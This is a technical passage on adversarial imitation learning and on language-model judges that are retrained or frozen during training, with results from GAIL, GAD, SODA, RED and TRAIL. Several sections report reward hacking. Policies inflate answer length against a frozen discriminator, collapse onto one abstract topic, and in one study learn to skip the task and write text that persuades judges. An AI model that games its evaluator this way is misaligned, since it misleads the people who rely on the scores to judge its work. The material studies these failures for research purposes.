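# Discriminator–policy dynamics in adversarial imitation learning and their lessons for language-model judges that adapt

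## How a discriminator supplies the reward

In imitation learning, a system learns a task from examples of someone doing it. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, needs a reward, which is a number that rates what the system has just done. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the two by the human expert's role, which is to evaluate behaviour in reinforcement learning and to demonstrate it in imitation learning. Demonstrating is often easier. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning*, give the examples of walking and swimming, which people learn mostly by watching and would struggle to describe mathematically.

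In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from that of the policy, the system being trained. The discriminator's score serves as the policy's reward. Both keep learning, so the reward changes as the policy does. Researchers in robotics and control have worked with such loops since 2016. Since 2025, several groups have built them from language models, in which one model writes answers and another, the judge, scores them while it is also being trained. How much of the experience from robotics and control applies to language models depends on what the discriminator's score measures.

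### Copying actions and inferring rewards

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning. The input is the state (the situation the expert faced), and the correct output is the action the expert took.

Cloning takes little compute and can work well with enough data, but the demonstrations cover only the states an expert visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of this weakness. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the expert's states. One mistake can take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where its error rate could be anything, and later mistakes can take it even further from the expert's states. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε, compared with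 Tε if mistakes were independent. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the policy would make one mistake on average if mistakes were independent, but it could make one at every step if they compound.

This is a worst case, but *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions, even one that can query the expert during training. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, DAgger, a method by Ross and colleagues, achieves growth roughly linear in T. DAgger lets the policy act and asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reaches, so it needs an expert who is available during training.

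Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than every alternative, then trains a policy on that reward. (Control papers usually use a cost, which is a reward with the sign flipped.) Because the reward covers whole trajectories, a policy that returns to the expert's path after a mistake scores higher than one that keeps drifting, so compounding error is no longer a special problem. Many of these algorithms need a lot of computation because they run reinforcement learning in an inner loop, once for each candidate reward.

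### From matching visits to training a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants a policy should pay for the reward function on the way. Their answer, GAIL, starts from the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy π visits each state s and takes each action a there, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s)

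Here γ is a discount factor just below one. No two policies have the same occupancy measure, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure is the expert's policy. A policy's expected total cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) · c(s, a) over all states and actions. For any cost function c, the difference in expected total cost between a policy and the expert therefore depends only on the difference between their occupancy measures.

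If inverse reinforcement learning can choose any cost function c, it can assign a positive cost wherever the policy goes more often than the expert and a negative cost wherever it goes less often. Only a policy that matches the expert leaves no difference to penalize or reward. Ho and Ermon prove this formally. With no restriction on the cost, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning returns a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's exactly. The costs act as Lagrange multipliers for the constraint that the two measures agree.

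Exact matching is no use with a finite set of demonstrations. In a large environment most state-action pairs never appear in the expert data, and an exact match would forbid the policy from ever visiting them. Earlier methods got round this by building costs from a handful of fixed features. That scales, but it fails if no mixture of those features explains what the expert does. Ho and Ermon instead allow any negative cost function and penalise those that give the expert's own actions a cost close to zero, the highest possible. With this penalty the distance between policy and expert becomes

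max over D of: [average of log D over expert pairs] + [average of log(1 − D) over policy pairs]

This is the objective of an ordinary two-class classifier, with D as its estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the policy, which makes it easy to get a sign wrong. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) warn of this reversal in a footnote to *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* The best value any classifier can reach equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they coincide. GAIL trains the policy to reduce this divergence, with an optional bonus for keeping its choices random.

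### The loop

In practice GAIL never solves the inner maximisation. It alternates small steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, raising D on pairs from the expert data and lowering it on the pairs just recorded. These policy samples are the negatives.
3. Score every recorded pair with the updated discriminator. The reward is −log(1 − D), which is large when D is close to one. For each action, estimate the discounted total of the rewards from that point on.
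4. Move the policy toward actions with higher totals, using an update rule called TRPO that caps how far the policy can shift in one step. Return to step 1.

The totals in step 3 address compounding error. If an action looks fine by itself but leads to states the expert never visits, the rewards that follow are poor and the update discourages the action. DAgger and GAIL both use feedback on the policy's own states, but DAgger gets it from a live expert, while GAIL gets it from a classifier and keeps the expert data fixed throughout.

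The discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks, which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced for producing images. In these networks, the generator's output goes straight into the discriminator, so the gradient can flow back from the discriminator to the generator. In control tasks, the consequences of an action depend on an environment with unknown dynamics, so no such gradient is available. The discriminator's output is instead used as a scalar reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm has to find by trial and error which actions raise it.

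Ho and Ermon tested the loop on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid run. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward, saved a few of its trajectories with about 50 state-action pairs each, and hid the reward from the imitators. They compared the loop with behavioural cloning and two of the older fixed-feature methods. The table gives average scores for the smallest datasets on the six harder tasks; higher is better.

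| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

Cloning caught up on several tasks with more data, but its results were erratic. On Walker it scored 5,947 from 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 from 18, and on Humanoid it never passed 60% of the expert's score, even with 240 demonstrations. The fixed-feature methods did well on Hopper but worse than a random policy on Ant. On the three classic tasks, including pole balancing, GAIL came close to the expert from a single demonstration, but the older methods did too in most cases.

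Plain cloning sometimes makes better use of a small dataset than a discriminator does. On Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, cloning from four demonstrations came close to the expert, while GAIL did worse than a random policy, which scores about −43.

GAIL needs little expert data but many samples from the policy. Four demonstrations provide about 200 expert state-action pairs. On HalfCheetah, the policy generated 50,000 pairs in each of 500 rounds, or 25 million in all, and on Humanoid it generated 75 million. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that training the experts on the true reward took about as many.

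Those experts were trained policies rather than people. After training more than 500,000 agents, Orsini and colleagues concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, because the design choices that work best differ between the two.

### What an ideal discriminator reports

Take one sample x, and write E for the expert's probability of producing it and P for the policy's. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of expert and policy samples, x contributes

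E · log D + P · log(1 − D)

to its objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives E / D = P / (1 − D), and therefore

D = E / (E + P)

Goodfellow and colleagues prove this as their first proposition. When the policy matches the expert, D is therefore one half everywhere. Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves E / P. The logarithm of D / (1 − D) is the discriminator's logit, the number a network computes before converting it to a probability. An ideal discriminator's logit is therefore log(E / P), the log density ratio between expert and policy, as Chirra, Teoh and colleagues state in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025).

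The discriminator is useful because it estimates the ratio between E and the policy's occupancy measure from samples alone. Nobody knows E, and in a control task nobody can compute the policy's occupancy measure either.

A two-action example shows the kind of reward this produces. The expert picks action A 80% of the time and action B 20%. The policy starts by picking A 20% of the time and B 80%. After each change in the policy, the discriminator retrains until it is optimal.

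| Policy's share of A | D(A) | D(B) | Log density ratio of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 1.00 | −0.22 |

The discriminator's score for action A falls from 0.80 to 0.50 as the policy improves, even though the action and the expert's behavior stay the same. The score falls because the policy comes to choose A as often as the expert does. If the policy overshoots and always chooses A, the score drops to 0.44 and the neglected action B earns the higher reward. Under GAIL's own formula, −log(1 − D), the reward for A falls from 1.61 to 0.96 to 0.69 as the policy improves, then to 0.59 when it overshoots.

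If the discriminator is frozen at the first row, A always receives a reward of 0.80 and B always 0.20. A policy that picks A a fraction p of the time then receives 0.2 + 0.6p on average. This is highest at p = 1, so maximising it drives the policy past the expert's 80% to picking A every time. Retraining the discriminator as the policy changes instead brings the policy to the expert's distribution of 80% A and 20% B, where both actions receive the same reward.

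The adaptive reward teaches the policy to choose B 20% of the time, as the expert does, whether B is healthy variety or a mistake. Settling at 80% A also depends on the discriminator keeping up with the policy. If it lags, it keeps rewarding A after the policy has reached 80%, and the policy can swing back and forth around that target.

### The same loop with language models

Applications to language models usually treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action, which ends the episode. With only one step, the occupancy measure reduces to the probability of each answer given the prompt, and the density ratio compares how likely the expert and the policy are to write that answer. Behavioural cloning becomes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the expert's text word by word. Compounding error then occurs across the words of one answer, because the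 model continues the expert's text during training but its own text in use.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces VARL, the closest match to GAIL so far. The policy and discriminator start as separate copies of the same language model, and the discriminator gets an extra output layer for classification. It learns to distinguish human-written answers from the policy's answers, using the same two-class objective as GAIL. The reward is D itself if the answer passes a verifier (a program that checks correctness) and zero if it fails.

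The verifier has no counterpart in GAIL, and an experiment on fixing bugs in Python programs shows why Damani and colleagues added it. The full method raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. With the discriminator as the only reward, the edits stayed small but accuracy did not improve. Edit size is easy to see in the demonstrations, unlike correctness. An ideal discriminator would also reward correctness, since the human fixes pass their tests more often than the policy's, but the trained one evidently learned much less of this difference.

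A trained discriminator falls further short of the ideal one on long answers than in the two-action example, where counting A's and B's gives the ratio directly. A long answer rarely occurs twice, and each prompt usually has only one expert answer, so the discriminator can estimate the ratio only from features that recur across prompts, such as phrasing or length. Some of these features have nothing to do with quality.

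Expert data can come from a model instead of people. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained smaller open models against a discriminator, using answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the expert data. GPT-4o graded the results on a test set of chat prompts. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning on the same answers and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. The margins are small, but on this test the method beat fine-tuning for all five models they tried, which varied in size and family.

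Their discriminator differs from GAIL's only in that it learns from pairs. It is trained to score the teacher's answer above the policy's answer to the same prompt, so it outputs a score with no fixed zero point rather than a probability. If the two answers are drawn independently, the ideal score is still the log density ratio, log(E / P), plus a constant that may differ between prompts.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

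Both of these language-model loops update the policy with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of an older algorithm called PPO. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces whatever beats the prediction. GRPO saves the memory a critic would take. It samples several answers to the same prompt (Chi and colleagues use eight) and takes the group's own average as the prediction. Each answer's advantage, the number that decides how strongly to reinforce or discourage it, is

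advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ)

According to *OR Else* (2026), the constant δ only prevents division by zero or a value near zero. Every word of an answer then receives the same advantage, so a good paragraph in a poor answer is penalized along with the rest. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alternative in which the discriminator scores each token (a word or piece of a word) separately.

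Subtracting the mean makes the overall level of the scores irrelevant. If retraining lowers the discriminator's score for all eight answers by the same amount, the update does not change. The unknown constant in a pairwise score cancels for the same reason.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. If four of eight answers are right and each is scored 1 for right or 0 for wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is right, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and that answer's advantage rises to +2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the formula thus gives the most weight to prompts where the answers are almost all right or almost all wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, which keeps the subtraction but drops the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations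 on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) adds a third treatment of the standard deviation, DAPO's, which discards groups where it is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a drawback of dropping the division, which is that hard prompts with a rare correct answer get less weight, though they may be among the most instructive.

When a discriminator supplies the reward, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also keeps the advantages large as the discriminator's scores converge. In the two-action example, when the policy picks A 25% of the time, D(A) is 0.76 and D(B) is 0.21, a gap of 0.55. A typical group of eight holds two A's and six B's, and GRPO gives each A an advantage of +1.73 and each B −0.58. When the policy picks A 75% of the time, the gap is only 0.07. A typical group now holds six A's and two B's, with advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, exactly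 as far apart as before. Without the division, they would be about an eighth as far apart as they were at 25%. Just past 80%, the gap changes sign, and GRPO pushes the policy back toward B at full strength. When the true gap is that small, the division also magnifies errors in the discriminator's estimates.

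## Deciding whether the judge should be retrained at all

Developers usually train a language model's reward model once, on a fixed dataset, and then freeze it while the policy learns. Adversarial imitation instead keeps retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest samples. Retraining needs a justification because it takes extra memory and compute and makes the policy optimize a reward that keeps changing.

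Whether a judge has a fixed target depends on what it estimates. The correctness of a sum does not depend on who wrote it, so a judge of correctness has the same target throughout training. It may be less accurate on new kinds of answers, and retraining can then repair it. A discriminator estimates a density ratio with the policy's probability in the denominator, so even a perfect discriminator is out of date once the policy changes.

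### What a frozen discriminator measures

For discriminators that learn from pairs, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal score is

log(E / N) + a constant for each prompt

where N is the probability of the answer among the negatives. If the negatives come from the current policy, N equals P and the score is the density ratio from the previous section. Freezing the discriminator fixes N at whatever the policy was doing when training stopped. In the two-action example, a discriminator frozen at the start keeps scoring A above B by 2.77 even after the policy has matched the expert.

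Another problem is that the proof assumes the expert and the negatives both give every possible answer some probability, while a real discriminator is trained on finite data that cover few of those answers. If neither the expert nor the early policy wrote a certain kind of answer, the network has to extrapolate its score. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores well, so it tends to find answers whose extrapolated scores are too high.

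Reward models trained on preferences have a version of this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that fitting a reward model to the first policy's answers gives an inconsistent estimate under later policies, so more data from the first policy would not remove the error. It proposes retraining the reward model every few policy updates, giving more weight to the old answers that the current policy is more likely to write than the first policy was. This improved results on summarisation and chat. Reweighting needs no new labels, but it can't supply examples of answers the first policy never wrote.

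### GAD with a live and a frozen discriminator

The distillation method that Ye, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, is called Generative Adversarial Distillation, or GAD. They took 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and obtained the teacher's answer to each. The discriminator minimises

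loss = −log sigmoid(score of teacher's answer − score of policy's answer)

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from zero to one. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the teacher's answer is two points ahead the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is two points behind the loss rises to 2.13.

Training begins with a warm-up epoch, one pass through the data. During this pass, the policy learns to predict the teacher's answers, as in ordinary fine-tuning, while the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the policy's. Two epochs of adversarial training follow, for about 2,400 steps in all.

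On GPT-4o's grading scale, a score of 50 means an answer is on par with GPT-4o's own reference answer. The table compares GAD with fine-tuning on the same teacher answers. The last two columns are averages over three test sets whose prompts come from other sources.

| Policy | LMSYS, fine-tuned | LMSYS, GAD | Other sets, fine-tuned | Other sets, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
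| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.6 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

On the other sets, fine-tuning left the 7B Qwen model's performance unchanged and made the 14B model slightly worse, while GAD improved both. Ma and colleagues later reran GAD on the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models with three different evaluators. GAD beat fine-tuning on average in all six combinations, by 0.1 to 2.4 points, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the evaluator.

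Warming up the policy and discriminator matters about as much as the adversarial training. The 7B model scored 50.8 on LMSYS with both warm-ups and 49.7 without the policy's, a drop Ye and colleagues attribute to the discriminator's task being too easy early on. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the model scored 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning alone, so retraining evidently did not make up for a discriminator that started out uninformative.

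To test a frozen discriminator, they fine-tuned a policy for one epoch, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the policy was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the 1,536-token limit, while the teacher's answers on the LMSYS test set average 329 tokens. When the discriminator kept updating alongside the policy, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

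The answer lengths suggest how this could happen. Fine-tuned policies average about 320 tokens on that test set, almost the same as the teacher, so the frozen discriminator probably had few very long answers from which to learn to penalise them. A live discriminator would receive such answers as negatives as soon as the policy wrote them.

Retraining did not fully remove the drift in length. The 14B model trained with GAD averages 439 tokens on the LMSYS test set, a third more than its teacher. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so the published models had passed a manual check on the feature that went wrong in the frozen run.

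The frozen discriminator had also trained against only one snapshot of one policy. That is a fair test of freezing a discriminator right after warm-up, but a judge trained on answers from many models might have taken longer to fail.

### Oysters and microplastics

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) reports a more striking failure. Its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), uses the judge's estimate of D as the policy's only reward, apart from a format check. In one experiment, the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had to write a plausible research-paper abstract. The expert data were 5,000 biomedical abstracts, but the prompt gave no topic, so the policy could learn what to write about only through the reward.

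One run used a co-trained judge and the other a frozen one, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. With the frozen judge, reward rose steadily, but after 2,000 steps 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The wording varied, but the two abstracts that Bou and colleagues print in full both give the oysters' mean shell length as 57.2 mm. With the co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, but their diversity, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of the texts, dipped and then recovered to about its starting level.

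The two judges differed in much more than whether they were frozen:

| | Frozen judge | Co-trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
| Training on this task | None, only a prompt | Throughout the run |
| Input | The policy's abstract beside a real one | One abstract |
| Told the field is biomedical | Yes | No |
| Reward | 1 if it takes the policy's abstract for the real one, otherwise 0 | Estimated D |

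Bou and colleagues gave Haiku the real abstract and the hint to make its job easier, and in that respect the comparison favours freezing. But Haiku never trained on the expert data. The comparison also has no control in which the same Qwen3-14B judge is trained on the first policy's abstracts and then frozen. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from retraining and how much from having trained on the task at all.

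Haiku could apparently detect the problem. When Bou and colleagues used the same model with a different prompt to measure how many abstracts were clearly biomedical, the oyster abstracts failed. As the reward, Haiku had to choose the abstract that looked real, so a convincing abstract on the wrong subject could win.

There is still good reason to think that freezing the judge contributed to the collapse. A frozen judge that scores abstracts one at a time has no record of what the policy has already written, so the thousandth oyster paper can score as high as the first. A co-trained judge is trained on negatives that include many oyster papers and expert data that includes few or none, so it learns to treat the subject itself as a sign of the policy. In terms of the density ratio, P rises for oyster papers while E stays the same, so the reward falls. This argument applies to any frozen judge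 that scores answers separately.

### Stronger frozen judges

A natural response is to freeze a better judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled setting. A large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard and scored about 164,000 answers from zero to nine. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce these scores and then served as frozen judges while other models trained against them. The scored answers came from a pool of models, so these judges did not have the single-snapshot weakness of the frozen GAD discriminator.

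Judges that gave a score immediately failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the policies reached the maximum reward from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

Judges that first wrote out their reasoning looked much better because their policies' gold-standard scores kept rising. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring policy had learned to avoid the task and write text designed to persuade a judge. This strategy also worked on the gold standard and on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. On that benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a reasoning judge beat the baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing.

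Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted any of this. On a fixed set of answers, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more (87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement) than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (85.9). Liu and colleagues did not retrain any judge during policy training, so whether retraining would have helped is unknown. A judge that kept learning from the gold standard's scores would presumably have developed the same blind spot as the gold standard. A judge that could compare the policy's answers with human ones might have done better, because people rarely write that way.

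### When a frozen judge is good enough

Freezing the judge has advantages. It gives the policy a stable target and lets an auditor examine one judge instead of a series. GAD's discriminator changed at each of roughly 1,600 adversarial steps, and a test of one version may not apply to the next. However, *Cooper* (2025) reports stable accuracy for a reward model that trains alongside the policy. Scores from a frozen judge are also easier to compare over time. A live discriminator's score for the same good action falls as the policy improves, as in the two-action example, so a chart of the reward can make improvement look like failure.

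Some frozen judges stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that was calibrated on answers from four other models, then frozen and used to train a small Qwen3 model on questions with known answers. In runs of 25,600 samples each, the judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Answers grew longer during training, but the added length did not increase their reward.

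*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tracked how well a frozen critic ranked answers in six training runs. Ranking accuracy did not change significantly in five of them. In the sixth, it fell from 0.968 to 0.932 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) while the share of answers the policy finished fell from 36% to 2%. The critic had never trained on such unfinished answers. Even in the healthy runs, the best cut-off between good and bad answers moved between 0.33 and 0.64, so a score of 0.5 did not mean the same thing throughout, although the critic could still tell which of two answers was better. This shift matters little under GRPO, which compares answers within a group, but it can badly mislead someone who reads a rising average score as progress.

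These results fit the distinction between rewarding correctness and rewarding likeness to an expert. If the task has right answers, a frozen judge can work, and periodic checks against an answer key will show when it stops working. The case for retraining is much stronger when the reward measures likeness to expert data.

The case for retraining the judge is not conclusive, because imitation can also work without a live discriminator. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected one set of answers from the untrained policy and never refreshed it. After a brief warm-up, it used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate judge, to train the policy to favour the teacher's answers over those it had collected. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7B model took about 4 hours instead of 40.

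Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the old negatives with fresh ones partway through, and the scores fell. The 3B Qwen model's score dropped from 49.2 to 48.5 with new negatives at step 100 and to 47.8 at step 200. They suggest that the improved policy's answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the contrast between the two provided less training signal.

SODA takes GAD's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning it, so differences of a point or so deserve some caution. More importantly, SODA's policy learns from a fixed set of answers and never generates new ones for a judge to score, so it can't learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, which is what went wrong in the frozen GAD run. SODA's results are a good reason to try its method first when the only goal is to distil a teacher into a small model, since it needs less compute, but they don't show that reinforcement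 learning against a frozen discriminator is safe.

### Fixed imitation rewards in control

Control researchers asked the same question years earlier. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) introduced RED, an imitation reward fitted without using the policy's samples. RED estimates the support of the expert's behaviour, the set of state-action pairs the expert ever produces.

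RED starts with a neural network whose weights are random and stay fixed. A second network learns to predict the first one's output, but only on the expert's state-action pairs. Its predictions are good near the expert data and usually poor elsewhere, so the error indicates how unfamiliar a pair is. The reward is

reward = exp(−k · squared prediction error)

with the constant k set so that most expert pairs score close to one. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the rest.

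With four demonstrations per task, RED roughly equalled GAIL on Hopper (3,626 against 3,614) and did better on Ant, but worse on HalfCheetah (3,072 against 4,516). Its results were also steadier, with a standard deviation on Walker of 21 against GAIL's 2,848. In a simulated driving task with one human demonstration, RED covered an average of 4,825 units of a 7,485-unit track before a collision, while GAIL covered 795. GAIL's policy often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after the discriminator changed. An extra penalty for ending a drive in an unfamiliar state gave RED some help on this task.

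The comparison on the standard tasks was uneven as well. The GAIL scores on those tasks match the ones Ho and Ermon published, and Ho and Ermon kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, whereas RED learned from complete ones. In a follow-up, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave both methods the thinned data:

| Task | RED | GAIL |
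|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,057 | 3,827 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 4,605 |
| Walker | 2,373 | 5,295 |
| Ant | 1,006 | 1,013 |
| Humanoid | 6,012 | 8,781 |

With sparse data, the estimated support probably has gaps, and good behaviour that falls into a gap earns little reward. A fixed reward also gives weak guidance to a policy that starts far from the expert, because everything the policy does looks about equally unfamiliar. Even with complete demonstrations, RED needed a policy initialised by behavioural cloning on HalfCheetah and Ant, while GAIL could start from a random one. A discriminator keeps changing which actions it rewards, which pushes the policy to explore. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) also names a distant starting policy as a weakness of RED, and proposes estimating the policy's distribution alongside the expert's,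 which brings back the adaptive element RED was designed to avoid.

Support estimation also ignores how often the expert takes each action. In the two-action example, the expert uses both A and B, so an ideal support reward would be 1 for either, and a policy that always chose B would score perfectly. A language model trained on such a reward could write the same acceptable abstract every time.

The 2020 follow-up combines the two kinds of reward by multiplying RED's score by D. The fixed part suppresses rewards far from the expert data, where the discriminator is least reliable, and the adaptive part still gives the policy feedback on what it does too often or too rarely. Switching from D alone to the product raised the score on Ant from 3,413 to 4,176. On Humanoid, the average rose only from 10,133 to 10,590, but the standard deviation fell from 1,859 to 52 because the policy's occasional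 crashes stopped.

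## Choosing what the judge compares

A discriminator lowers its training loss by using any feature that separates the expert's samples from the policy's, including shortcuts, which are features that have nothing to do with quality. Retraining makes the discriminator rely on shortcuts more, because the policy removes the relevant differences as it improves and leaves the irrelevant ones.

Suppose the behaviour b and an irrelevant feature c vary independently, both in the expert's samples and in the policy's. The ideal logit is then a sum of two log density ratios:

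log(E / P) = log(E(b) / P(b)) + log(E(c) / P(c))

As the policy approaches the expert, the first term goes to zero. The second stays the same if the policy can't change c. Without a shortcut, two actions with first terms of 0 and −2 get rewards of 0.69 and 0.13 under GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), so the policy learns to prefer the better one. If a shortcut subtracts 10 from both logits, both rewards fall below 0.0001 and the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

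### Extra blocks on the table

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) produced this failure with simulated robot arms and a discriminator that took camera images as input. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm remotely. One task was to lift a red block. A policy earned one point for each time step in which it had solved the task, up to 200.

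A version of GAIL scored about 165 on this task. Żołna and colleagues then added to the scene a blue block and a green block that the arm could ignore. Behavioural cloning did about as well as before, but the GAIL version's score fell to about 30.

The extra blocks did not distinguish the expert's episodes from the policy's, so an ideal discriminator would have ignored them. But with only 100 demonstrations, the network could memorise every starting layout and treat any other layout as a sign of the policy. Two checks support this explanation. The policy's score improved a lot when its training episodes started from the demonstrators' layouts. The discriminator also classified 25 held-out demonstrations as the policy's, while its scores for the training demonstrations approached one.

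This is partly overfitting to a small expert sample, but the usual remedies were not enough. The GAIL version already trained on randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images. Żołna and colleagues argue that general smoothing can't solve the problem, since the discriminator has to detect block positions in the image to reward lifting at all. More demonstrations wouldn't always help either. In another test, GAIL's performance dropped again when the gripper had a different colour in the demonstrations, a difference that collecting more of them wouldn't remove.

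Their remedy, TRAIL, needs a set of images that only irrelevant features could tell apart. They used the first ten frames of every episode, when the arm has hardly begun the task. The discriminator maximises

G(ordinary images) − G(early frames)

where G is the usual two-class objective. The second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. It reverses the training on those frames, so the discriminator unlearns whatever it was using to separate them.

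TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks and about 155 without them, and it also worked when the gripper colour changed. It still needed the random image changes; without them, it scored about 10 with the extra blocks. Results gradually worsened when more than about 20 early frames were used, presumably because later frames show the arm doing the task, so the constraint starts to erase relevant features too.

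Żołna and colleagues also simulated a discriminator that relies completely on a shortcut, by giving every expert frame a reward of 1 and every policy frame 0. The policy scored about half as much as TRAIL on plain lifting and less than 5 points with the extra blocks. It was probably able to learn only because its replay buffer, the store of past experience it trained on, also held the demonstrations.

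An earlier method, from *Visual Imitation with a Minimal Adversary* (Reed et al., 2018), restricts the discriminator more bluntly by training only a tiny discriminator on fixed visual features of each image. The features came from a network with random weights or from the policy's critic. When Żołna and colleagues tried the random features with the extra blocks, the best version beat cloning but stayed clearly below TRAIL. Random features make shortcuts harder to find, but they don't distinguish shortcuts from relevant features.

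*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) also divides the discriminator's features into causal and spurious ones. Without this division, according to the paper, the policy can settle in states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

Text has no obvious counterpart to TRAIL's early frames, because an answer addresses the task from its first words. Developers of language-model judges have instead restricted the judge's input.

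### Length as a shortcut

A language model can change the length of its answers, unlike the position of a block, so a policy can exploit length. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) studied length with a discriminator simple enough to inspect. Its method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the answer's mix of topics, and its length. A logistic regression estimates D from these numbers, their squares and their products, and the reward is log D.

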